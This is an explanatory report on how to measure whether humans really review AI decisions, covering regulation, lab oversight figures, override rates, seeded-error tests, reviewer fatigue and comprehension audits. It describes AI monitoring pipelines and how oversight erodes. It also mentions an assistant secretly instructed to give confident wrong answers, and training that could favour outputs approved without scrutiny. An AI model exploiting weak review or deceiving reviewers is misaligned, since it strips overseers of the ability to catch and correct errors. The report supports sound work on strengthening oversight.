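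A high share of unreviewed decisions may be harmless. An applicant whose permit the system wrongly fails to renew will probably notice and complain, and the agency can easily correct the error. The agency can also inspect a random sample of renewals afterwards. This would uncover a recurring fault, though it wouldn't lower the unreviewed share, because the decisions have already taken effect. Correcting errors afterwards works less well for withdrawals, since a family may fall behind on rent long before anyone hears its appeal. If the agency moved its reviewers from renewals to withdrawals, and each withdrawal took longer to read, they would review fewer decisions. The plain share would go up, even though most people would say that oversight had improved.

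### What governments already record

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, decisions that legislation authorises, and explicit consent. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a token gesture by a human does not take a decision outside the rule. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. This test is stricter than checking for a signature, and harder to apply to a million cases.

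The Court of Justice of the European Union tightened the boundary further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to explain it.

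The ruling suggests that the grade "a person decides" can mislead when computing an unreviewed share. A bank clerk may formally approve or reject every loan, which gives a share of 0 percent, yet refuse almost everyone with a low score. One check is how often clerks depart from the score. If they almost never do, the score probably determines the decision, although a clerk who examined every application carefully might also agree with a very good score.

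Article 22 does not require organisations to publish how many solely automated decisions they take. The EU's Digital Services Act does require some disclosure. When an online platform removes or restricts something a user has posted, it must give reasons, and all but the smallest platforms must send a copy to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each record shows whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated, so anyone can calculate what share of a platform's recorded decisions were fully automated and follow it over time. Very few other areas have data that allow this.

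However, the platforms fill in that field themselves. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports, and found many inconsistencies, especially for X. The database also omits posts that a platform's system checked and took no action on. And hiding one comment counts as one record, the same as closing someone's account, so a share calculated from the raw totals doesn't reflect how serious each decision is.

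In the United States, an executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI. As first published that December, the combined inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses, and the agencies classed 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. Guidance from April 2025 replaced those labels with "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects, which would include the SCHUFA score.

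An inventory can't show what share of decisions no person reviews, because it counts uses rather than decisions. A tool that helps with ten cases a year and one that screens ten million each take up one line. An auditor could still use the inventory to decide where to start counting, and the 227 uses would have been a manageable number to check.

### Figures from the AI laboratories

AI companies have begun to publish figures about their own work. None of these figures is the share of decisions that no person reviews, though they are easy to misread that way.

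Anthropic reports in its study of agent autonomy that, among its employees who use Claude Code, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. People may have been paying less attention, or the agent may have needed less correcting. The agent's success rate on the employees' hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which favours the second explanation. Interventions are a poor measure of how much people review, though, because someone who reads every line and finds nothing to fix never intervenes.

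Across Claude Code's wider user base, people supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. Newer users let it act without approving each step in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. They have moved from approving every step to intervening when they see a need. A strict count would record more unreviewed actions, but Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to step in when it matters. That view seems right for code that somebody will test before release. It is less convincing for actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing a customer, because the email will already have been sent by the time a person interrupts.

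Only 0.8 percent of the actions in the sample of nearly a million appeared to be irreversible, and 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share that no person reviewed could be higher or lower than the remaining 27 percent. It could be higher because "in some way" covers much more than examining an action before it happens, and lower because Anthropic can't see reviews that its customers carry out later in their own systems. Most of the actions were also too minor to count as consequential decisions. The difference between tasks is more informative. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

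In September 2026 Anthropic went further with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research and development AI performs, how well people and monitors oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Claude "leads" 26 percent of this research and development as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February, a figure that made headlines. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind the figure, which the research group Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

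So the 26 percent describes how people and Claude divide the work. The unreviewed share of that work is zero if the supervisors examine every result before anyone uses it, but it could be most of the work if they glance at a summary. Anthropic derived the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

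The figures on oversight come closer to what is needed to calculate the share of decisions that no person reviews. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and in August its monitoring software analysed more than a billion of their decisions. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before it happens and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or somewhat over 21,000 in the month. A second system checks the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a human.

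By this route, people see about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that a machine has flagged as suspicious. They also see agents' work in other ways, such as code review. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has said human code review is now a bottleneck in its development, which implies that people still review some of the code. Most of the billion decisions were presumably trivial, such as which file to open next. Nobody can calculate the share of consequential decisions that no person reviews without a list of those decisions, and the company that holds the logs is best placed to make one.

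Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI says in its account of research acceleration, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If researchers had spent all their working time checking the agents, they would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent activity. That might be enough, since an agent can run for an hour and produce a single number. Over roughly the same period, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

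OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the tokens, or short pieces of text, that its agents write. This is weaker evidence about who makes the important decisions than it seems. A recommendation to start an expensive training run fits into a paragraph, while the code for the run may fill thousands of lines. Like the plain share of decisions, a share of tokens doesn't account for how important each decision is.

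Outsiders have had some chance to check such claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It is useful for readers to know that an independent group has looked at the evidence, but they can't retrace its reasoning themselves.

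### Asking about the largest decisions

A laboratory makes very few decisions about whether to train or release a model, so a percentage says little about them. For these, Chan and colleagues propose a survey, the seventh of their fourteen metrics. Each time researchers make a high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or deploying a model, they would record what AI contributed. They would tick every description that applies:

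- AI generated the options that people chose from.
- AI supplied analysis that informed the decision.
- AI drafted the memo or other documents.
- People adopted an AI recommendation without significant changes.
- AI flagged a risk that changed the decision.

They would also rate how crucial the AI's involvement was and describe what oversight they exercised over it.

The survey detects AI influence on decisions that people do review, which the unreviewed share misses. A committee that chooses among three plans has reviewed its decision by any ordinary definition, even if an AI system wrote all three and the committee considered no others. The survey item about adopting recommendations unchanged resembles the question in the SCHUFA case, but applies to board decisions instead of loans.

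Chan and colleagues suggest adding the questions to the approval forms that companies already use for major decisions. Each company would first have to define which decisions are high-stakes. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might play down the AI's part to protect their reputations. Because the answers would also reveal much about a company's strategy, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with published industry-wide totals.

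Surveys like this call for caution. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's internal survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk. It cited the small sample, the coarse questions, their framing, and earlier research in which people had trouble giving calibrated answers to similar questions. A form that someone fills in on the day of a decision should suffer less from vague recall than a general opinion survey, but it would share the other weaknesses.

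Permission lists, the last of the fourteen metrics, avoid the problem of self-assessment. A company writes down which actions its AI systems may take and what human approval, if any, each action needs. The actions might include changing the code that runs its products, starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data. Chan and colleagues think most of this work is fairly easy, because a company that uses AI agents has to decide on their permissions anyway. A summary such as "AI systems cannot change production code on their own" would reveal little to competitors.

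The list describes policy, which can differ from the practice the survey covers. For example, managers may grant exceptions freely or approve whatever arrives. But the list is definite enough for an auditor to compare with the logs. If the list requires a person to approve every training run, and the logs contain runs that began without approval, the auditor has found unreviewed decisions that the company's own count would have recorded as reviewed.

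## Checking whether human review is real

Caseworkers review decisions in order to stop the wrong ones. An agency's logs may show that a caseworker opened a file and approved the decision two minutes later, but not whether she would have stopped it if it had been wrong. The agency can look for signs that reviewers usually leave when they examine a file, such as time spent or comments written. It can also give reviewers decisions with known mistakes and count how many they stop, which takes more work but is a much better test.

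### Time, overrides and comments

Time per case is the easiest trace to collect. If nobody can read a benefits file in under four minutes, a caseworker who approves 40 of them in ten minutes hasn't read them. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the caseworker did read the file, because it can sit open during a phone call. Trends help a little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and for times that don't rise when the work gets more complicated.

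The override rate is the proportion of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. A low rate may mean that the system is good or that nobody is checking it. Suppose reviewers override 2 percent of 1,000 decisions, or 20 of them. At least three situations would produce that figure:

| Situation | Wrong AI decisions | Wrong decisions stopped | Right decisions overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
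|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI errs in 2% of cases, reviewers catch every error | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| AI errs in 10% of cases, reviewers catch a fifth | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| AI errs in 10% of cases, reviewers override one case in 50 at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 116 |

In the last row, review makes the results worse than if the AI system had worked alone, perhaps because a manager expects to see some overrides.

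The general relation is:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

The catch rate is the proportion of wrong AI outputs that reviewers notice and stop, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of correct outputs that they stop by mistake. The override rate depends on both of these and on how often the AI is wrong, all of which are unknown, so a falling override rate is as ambiguous as a low one.

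It is harder to comment on work without reading it. But a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may not comment, and a reviewer who must comment can type "looks good".

### What code review records show

Software teams keep the best records of these traces. When a developer proposes a change to the code, the platform logs who approved it and what they wrote. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer merged, and the company met it in the tenth month. By then the total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

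The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People left written comments on about 39 percent of all changes at first and 21 percent later, while the share they approved without a comment stayed near 50 percent. Among the changes that a person reviewed, the share approved without a comment therefore rose from roughly 56 to 69 percent.

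Some overloaded reviewers had probably started approving changes with little scrutiny, but other findings make it less clear how much review had weakened. The share of changes that people commented on nearly halved, but the total number of changes had tripled, so people commented on more changes than before. They also wrote about 9 percent more comments on AI-written changes than on other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they point out that many defects never lead to a reversal. A company whose people read less of its code may also take longer to notice that something needs reversing.

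AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval. That time includes waiting in a queue, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers read more closely. The figures come from a single company that was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending for it, so they may not be typical.

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The share of changes with a human review barely changed for those without detectable AI use, going from about 78 to 79 percent. For changes with detectable AI use, it was 71 percent in June 2026. The share fell most, from about 49 to 20 percent, among 42 "fleet" accounts, each of which had merged at least 300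 changes in a single quarter. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines, down from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 on changes without detectable AI use and 1.44 on those with it in June 2026.

Several things other than a loss of attention could explain these numbers. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the group without detectable AI use must include a lot of AI-written code. Weighting each repository by its number of regular contributors removes the gap in review rates between the two groups, which suggests that a few very busy repositories account for it. Much of the fall for fleet accounts also comes from repositories that were not active throughout the period. In the repositories that stayed active, people still reviewed 44 percent of fleet changes in June 2026.

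The monthly totals that Bodkin and colleagues publish imply that, for changes without detectable AI use, comments per reviewed change fell by a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10, while the average change grew from about 370 to 600 lines. So most of the fall in comments per line comes from changes getting longer. The line counts include program-generated files, which few people would read closely. If the extra lines are mostly generated files, reviewers may be nearly as attentive as they were, but if they are code that somebody ought to read, attention per line may have fallen by half.

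Bodkin and colleagues use such figures only to decide where to look more closely, and say that stable figures don't prove comprehension. Neither study can show how many mistakes the silent approvals let through.

### Planting known mistakes

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation places among real cases to see whether a reviewer notices it. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same for people who oversee AI agents, and call the planted items canaries.

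Suppose a benefits agency wants to know how well its caseworkers review an AI system's proposals to stop people's payments. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose realistic errors. Staff outside the review team collect mistakes the system has really made, from appeals, complaints and earlier audits, and rebuild them in new files. Each file has to contain enough information for a competent reviewer to spot the problem. The team fixes the mix of obvious and subtle errors in advance, because a set of obvious ones would flatter the reviewers.
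2. Keep the reviewers blind. They may know that the agency runs such tests, but not when, or on which cases. The seeded cases arrive through the normal queue in the normal format, and rarely enough that nobody starts to expect them.
3. Make the errors harmless. Someone outside the team keeps the list and withdraws every seeded decision before it takes effect, whatever the reviewer did with it.
4. Include cases that experts have confirmed are correct. Without them the agency can't count false alarms, and a caseworker who rejected everything would get a perfect catch rate.
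5. Write the scoring rule before the test. It has to settle, for instance, whether rejecting a faulty case for an unrelated reason counts as a catch.

If the caseworkers stop 60 of 200 seeded errors, the catch rate is 30 percent, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95 percent interval of about 24 to 37 percent. If the agency had planted only 20 errors and the caseworkers had stopped 6, the catch rate would still be 30 percent, but the interval would be 15 to 52 percent, too wide to be of much use. Both intervals assume that the results are independent. If four caseworkers handled all 200 seeded errors, the agency would know less about the rest of its staff than the interval suggests.

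The catch rate covers only the cases that people review. If they review 80 percent of cases and catch 30 percent of the errors in them, review stops about 24 percent of all errors. Out of 100 wrong decisions, 20 never reach a caseworker, caseworkers stop 24 of the other 80, and 76 take effect. This assumes that errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed cases and, less safely, that seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

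The test also makes the override rate more informative. Suppose the caseworkers wrongly stop 2 of 400 correct cases, a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, and override 2 percent of real cases. Rearranging the formula gives the system's error rate:

error rate = (override rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (2 − 0.5) ÷ (30 − 0.5) ≈ 5 percent

The agency should treat this as a rough estimate. If the true false-alarm rate were 1.5 percent, which we can't rule out from two false alarms in 400, the same calculation would give an error rate below 2 percent. An agency using the formula needs many more correct cases in the test.

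### How often people accept a wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three laboratory experiments that worked much like a seeded-error test. The 1,372 participants were given seven reasoning puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. Most could consult an AI assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others.

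In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 79.8 percent of its wrong answers, a catch rate of about 20 percent, and rejected 7.3 percent of its right answers. People without the assistant solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

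Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. It may not explain every wrong answer that people accepted. People working alone solved fewer than half of the puzzles, so some of those who followed bad advice may have thought hard and still missed the mistake. An employer would want to know why people missed the mistakes, because urging them to pay attention won't help those who lack the knowledge.

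The third experiment suggests that attention was part of the problem. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they consulted, more than the control group's 20.0 percent but still less than half. They also rejected fewer right answers, 7.8 percent compared with 12.4 percent, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so it is unclear which helped.

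None of this gives a catch rate for a hospital or a benefits office. Caseworkers know their field, and the systems they review are seldom wrong as often as half the time. But reviewers in most offices get little feedback, and one who approves a wrong decision may never hear about it. Agencies can provide some feedback by seeding errors and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

### Errors nobody thought to plant

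Seeded errors cover only the kinds of mistake their designers thought of. A team that builds them from past appeals will miss any kind of mistake that people never appeal against. It is also hard to plant a fault that shows up only across many cases, such as flagging too many seasonal workers. And reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases, which would raise the catch rate even though they catch no more real errors.

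The agency can cover some of this by drawing a random sample of approved decisions and having experts decide them again without seeing the AI system's answer or the first reviewer's. This can find errors nobody expected. It costs more per error found, because most of the sampled decisions will be correct, and it won't reveal mistakes the experts also make.

A harder objection is that reviewers may see an error and have reasons not to act on it. This is the issue in the American dispute over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, owns the algorithm and has used it in managing care for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run form of American public health insurance for older people. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained the records of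 a patient named Walter, for whom the algorithm had estimated a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before the decision to stop paying for her care, a NaviHealth medical director cited that estimate in asserting that she no longer met the criteria for coverage, so on paper a doctor had looked at the case and given a reason.

*STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) reports that NaviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and later within 1 percent. On a stay of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* describes this as an overall target, which would allow a longer stay for one patient only if shorter stays for others offset it. When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to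 the algorithm. The plaintiffs in a class action allege in their *Amended Complaint* (2024) that the company also disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections.

UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage and that the lawsuit has no merit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota hasn't ruled on the central allegations. In March 2026 it ordered the company to produce documents on how the tool works and whether it was designed to replace doctors' judgement, according to HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026). The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) shows the parties were still preparing expert evidence in September.

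If the reporting is right, the override rate at NaviHealth reflected the target more than anyone's medical opinion. A seeded-error test there would probably have found a low catch rate, and managers might have responded with training that the staff didn't need. A classroom version of the test, without the target, might have found a high catch rate that had little to do with what happened at work. A test is therefore more useful if it records separately whether reviewers noticed an error, whether they objected, and whether the decision changed. If caseworkers noticed 120 of 200 seeded errors but stopped only 60, training might help with the 80 they missed, but only a change in targets or authority would help with the 60 they noticed and let through.

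The case also shows why successful appeals are a poor substitute for a test. The complaint, as quoted in Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, alleges that the model has a 90 percent error rate and that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. The 90 percent is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, 18 of them successful. People with strong cases may be the most likely to appeal, so the other 9,980 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong. A court would learn far more from re-examining a random sample of a few hundred denials.

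### Whether overseeing wears reviewers down

Reviewers with enough time and authority may still get worse at the job by doing it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an AI agent has to pursue their own goal, judge whether each step is correct and foresee what it might lead to, while the agent produces text faster than they can read it. The agent keeps asking for approval, and most of its requests are harmless, so people stop looking closely. They start trusting a plan because it reads well, or code because it passes its tests. With less practice at checking and weighing evidence, they become less able to catch the next mistake.

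This extends Bainbridge's point about plant operators, whose skills faded because the machinery did their work. Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage may feed back into the AI systems. Developers often train and evaluate systems on whether people approve of their outputs. Tired reviewers tend to approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training could favour outputs that get approved without much scrutiny. Reviewing would then get harder even if the reviewers stayed the same.

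Their paper is an argument based on other people's research, much of which studied people using AI to write or program rather than professional reviewers followed for months. They present the feedback loop as a possibility. They also consider the objection that users will adapt, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent interrupt it more often than new users do, which is some evidence that they can.

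An agency could help settle this by planting comparable sets of errors, every few months, in the cases reviewed by two groups of caseworkers. One group would only review, and the other would spend part of each week deciding cases without AI. If reviewing makes people worse at catching errors, the catch rate should fall further in the first group.

Mitchell and colleagues don't think any single remedy is enough, and propose combining several kinds:

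- Add friction at important moments. Reviewers record their own view before they see the AI system's, or say what evidence would change their mind.
- Save people's attention for decisions that need it, by setting limits on what an agent may do alone, grouping related actions for review and leaving routine checks to software.
- Monitor the reviewing itself through time, overrides, requests for more information, seeded errors and later audits.
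- Have people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and train them to notice when their attention is slipping.
- Schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and share long or high-stakes work among several reviewers.
- Choose reviewers who know the field and don't benefit from approval, and remove output targets that discourage scrutiny.

The last of these seems the most relevant to the cases above. NaviHealth's alleged target penalised disagreement with the algorithm, and the software company's target counted merged changes, which a reviewer who raises problems can only slow down. Friction takes time, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes such as performance appraisal. They suggest responding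 to missed seeded errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. Staff who expect to be punished for missing them have a good reason to hunt for the planted cases.

### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs of malfunction, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

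Most of these requirements concern what overseers are able to do. Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors and doesn't require anyone to measure that rate. Bodkin and colleagues note that it also doesn't specify how much overseers must understand. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test of whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. According to the paper, detecting errors depends on how detectable they are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A provider can supply a clear display and a stop button without knowing any of this about the office that will use them. A seeded-error test in that office would provide evidence on all three.

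Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 takes effect on 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so an organisation needs to check which timetable applies to its system.

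## Testing what responsible people understand

Under European law, overseers are expected to understand their systems, and the most direct way to find out whether they do is to ask them. An unaided check is a test of that understanding taken without AI help, because answers supplied by an AI assistant would show little about what the person understands. It can reveal gaps that seeded errors miss. A caseworker may reject every planted case because it looks odd, yet not know why the system produced it or what would stop it from happening again.

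### Examining the people behind a piece of work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that develop advanced AI, though nobody has run one yet. Lin and colleagues called for a minimum level of understanding, and the audits would turn that into a procedure with consequences.

The auditors first choose a *contribution*, a piece of research or development that changes the company's products or beliefs and that some person or team is accountable for. Examples include an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change to how the company trains a model. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for understanding all of it, including the parts an agent wrote.

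Auditors pick some contributions at random and others because something looks wrong, such as rising output with fewer review comments. They need expert technical skills in the subject. They read the code, the results and the records of past decisions, and draw up questions, all without telling the team. Auditors can drop a case they picked on suspicion if the risk is low or the records already show that people understood the work, and they explain why in a short report. They can't drop randomly chosen cases, because that would bias the statistics.

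The team hears about the audit only then. The meeting follows soon enough that people who don't understand the work can't learn it in time. If the meeting isn't held by the deadline, the company must treat the contribution as failed until the meeting takes place.

The meeting lasts about ninety minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI tools to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or compose an answer. If they learned something only after the work was finished, they have to say so, because the audit concerns what they understood at the time. The auditors expect different depths of understanding for different topics:

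| Depth | Topics | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the process the team followed | A thorough grasp, including edge cases and reasons for decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | Good knowledge and evidence of proper care |
| Limited | The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

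Each important point needs at least one contributor who can answer questions about it, but no single person has to know everything. If an expert leaves and the others keep building on that person's work, they have to learn what the expert knew, within about two months for an important system.

The team can pass, pass conditionally or fail. It passes conditionally if its gaps are in less critical parts or were left by a recent departure, and it gets a deadline for closing them. It fails if it lacks a significant part of the understanding it needs. The company must then pause all releases, including internal ones, of every system that depends on the contribution until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, which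 relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that nobody gains extra time to study.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases, which they had Claude draft. In the first, a team lead explains well how a program runs experiments automatically and passes the best resulting model to other teams. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead says the program excludes it. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a crashed run could come out on top. Nobody in the room knows whether that has ever happened. The team fails, although people had reviewed every change and all the automatic tests had passed.

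In the second case, an engineer repeated a test after getting a strange result and reported only the second run. She can't justify leaving out the first, but she had noticed the anomaly, listed three possible causes and recorded the decision to move on. She passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the audit assesses understanding, not scientific judgement. The two seem hard to separate here, since someone who can't say why discarding a result was legitimate arguably doesn't understand the analysis, and another auditor might have failed her.

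A pilot should show how often auditors disagree. Bodkin and colleagues would have them grade separately and expect them to agree at least 90 percent of the time. This standard is weak if most grades are passes, because two auditors who each passed 95 percent of topics at random would agree on about 90 percent of them (0.95² + 0.05²).

### How many audits are enough

Suppose that a share *f* of a company's contributions would fail an audit. A contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance *P* of finding at least one failure is therefore

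P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Solving for *n* gives the number of audits needed:

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)

If 10 percent of contributions would fail and the company wants a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them, n = ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 21.9, so it needs 22 audits. Bodkin and colleagues give the numbers for other cases:

| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
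|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Now suppose that all 22 contributions pass. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, this would happen about one time in ten, so the company has fairly good evidence that the rate is lower than that. It has little evidence that the rate is below 5 percent, because at 5 percent, 22 passes in a row would still happen about a third of the time. In a laboratory that completes 1,000 contributions in a quarter, a 5 percent rate would mean 50 that nobody there understands well enough. The probability that the rate is below 10 percent also depends on what people had reason to believe before the audits, so the 22 passes alone don't establish that it is 90 percent.

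The calculation assumes that the auditors choose at random and recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, a true failure rate of 10 percent looks like 5 percent, and the company needs 45 audits instead of 22. The passes also give no evidence about anything the questions left out.

Twenty-two audits are enough to detect a widespread lack of understanding, but far too few to show whether understanding is declining. A company would need about 200 audits in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10 to 20 percent. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to record minor gaps in understanding as well, which should be more common than failures and so reveal a trend sooner.

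### Objections to the audits

Contributors might cram for the meeting or secretly get answers from an AI system during it. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unseen questions and follow-up questions to make this difficult, and on a ban on punishing individuals to make it less tempting. Auditors may also fail a team that they suspect of cheating. Cramming would at least improve people's understanding, but it would distort the statistics, which would measure how well teams prepare instead of what they knew when they approved the work.

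A company could use an audit to scapegoat engineers for a system that nobody could realistically follow. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". Bodkin and colleagues reply that the audit asks only about things the contributors are supposed to control, judges the team as a whole, and must not affect anyone's performance review. The last rule would be hard to enforce because managers receive the report, and colleagues whose release is on hold will probably find out who couldn't answer.

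Auditors may also have reasons to be lenient. Internal auditors face pressure from managers who have a release date to meet, and external auditors may depend on the company for income or access. The proposed remedies are to have someone other than the company choose the auditors, to rotate them regularly, and to have a board check their work. Bodkin and colleagues concede that today's outside evaluators mostly rely on access that companies grant voluntarily, so they may not be free to report failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.

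A pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting onboarding and access to systems. That comes to about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. They consider the audits well worth this time at the few laboratories with the most advanced models, but accept that a shortage of experts may make it hard to extend them to everyone who automates AI research. Measuring a trend with 200 audits would take about 9,000 auditor hours at the same rate.

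### How nuclear operators prove what they know

Bodkin and colleagues mention the licensing of nuclear operators as a precedent. In the United States, anyone who works the controls of a power reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Candidates must pass a written examination and an operating test, which includes handling faults in a simulated control room. Once licensed, they take another operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination at least every two years.

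Comprehension audits lack an operating test. They mostly test whether people can explain a system, whereas a simulator shows whether operators notice that something has gone wrong and can bring the plant back under control. A benefits agency could run a similar test by giving the head of its fraud unit a copy of her system with a hidden fault and watching what she does.

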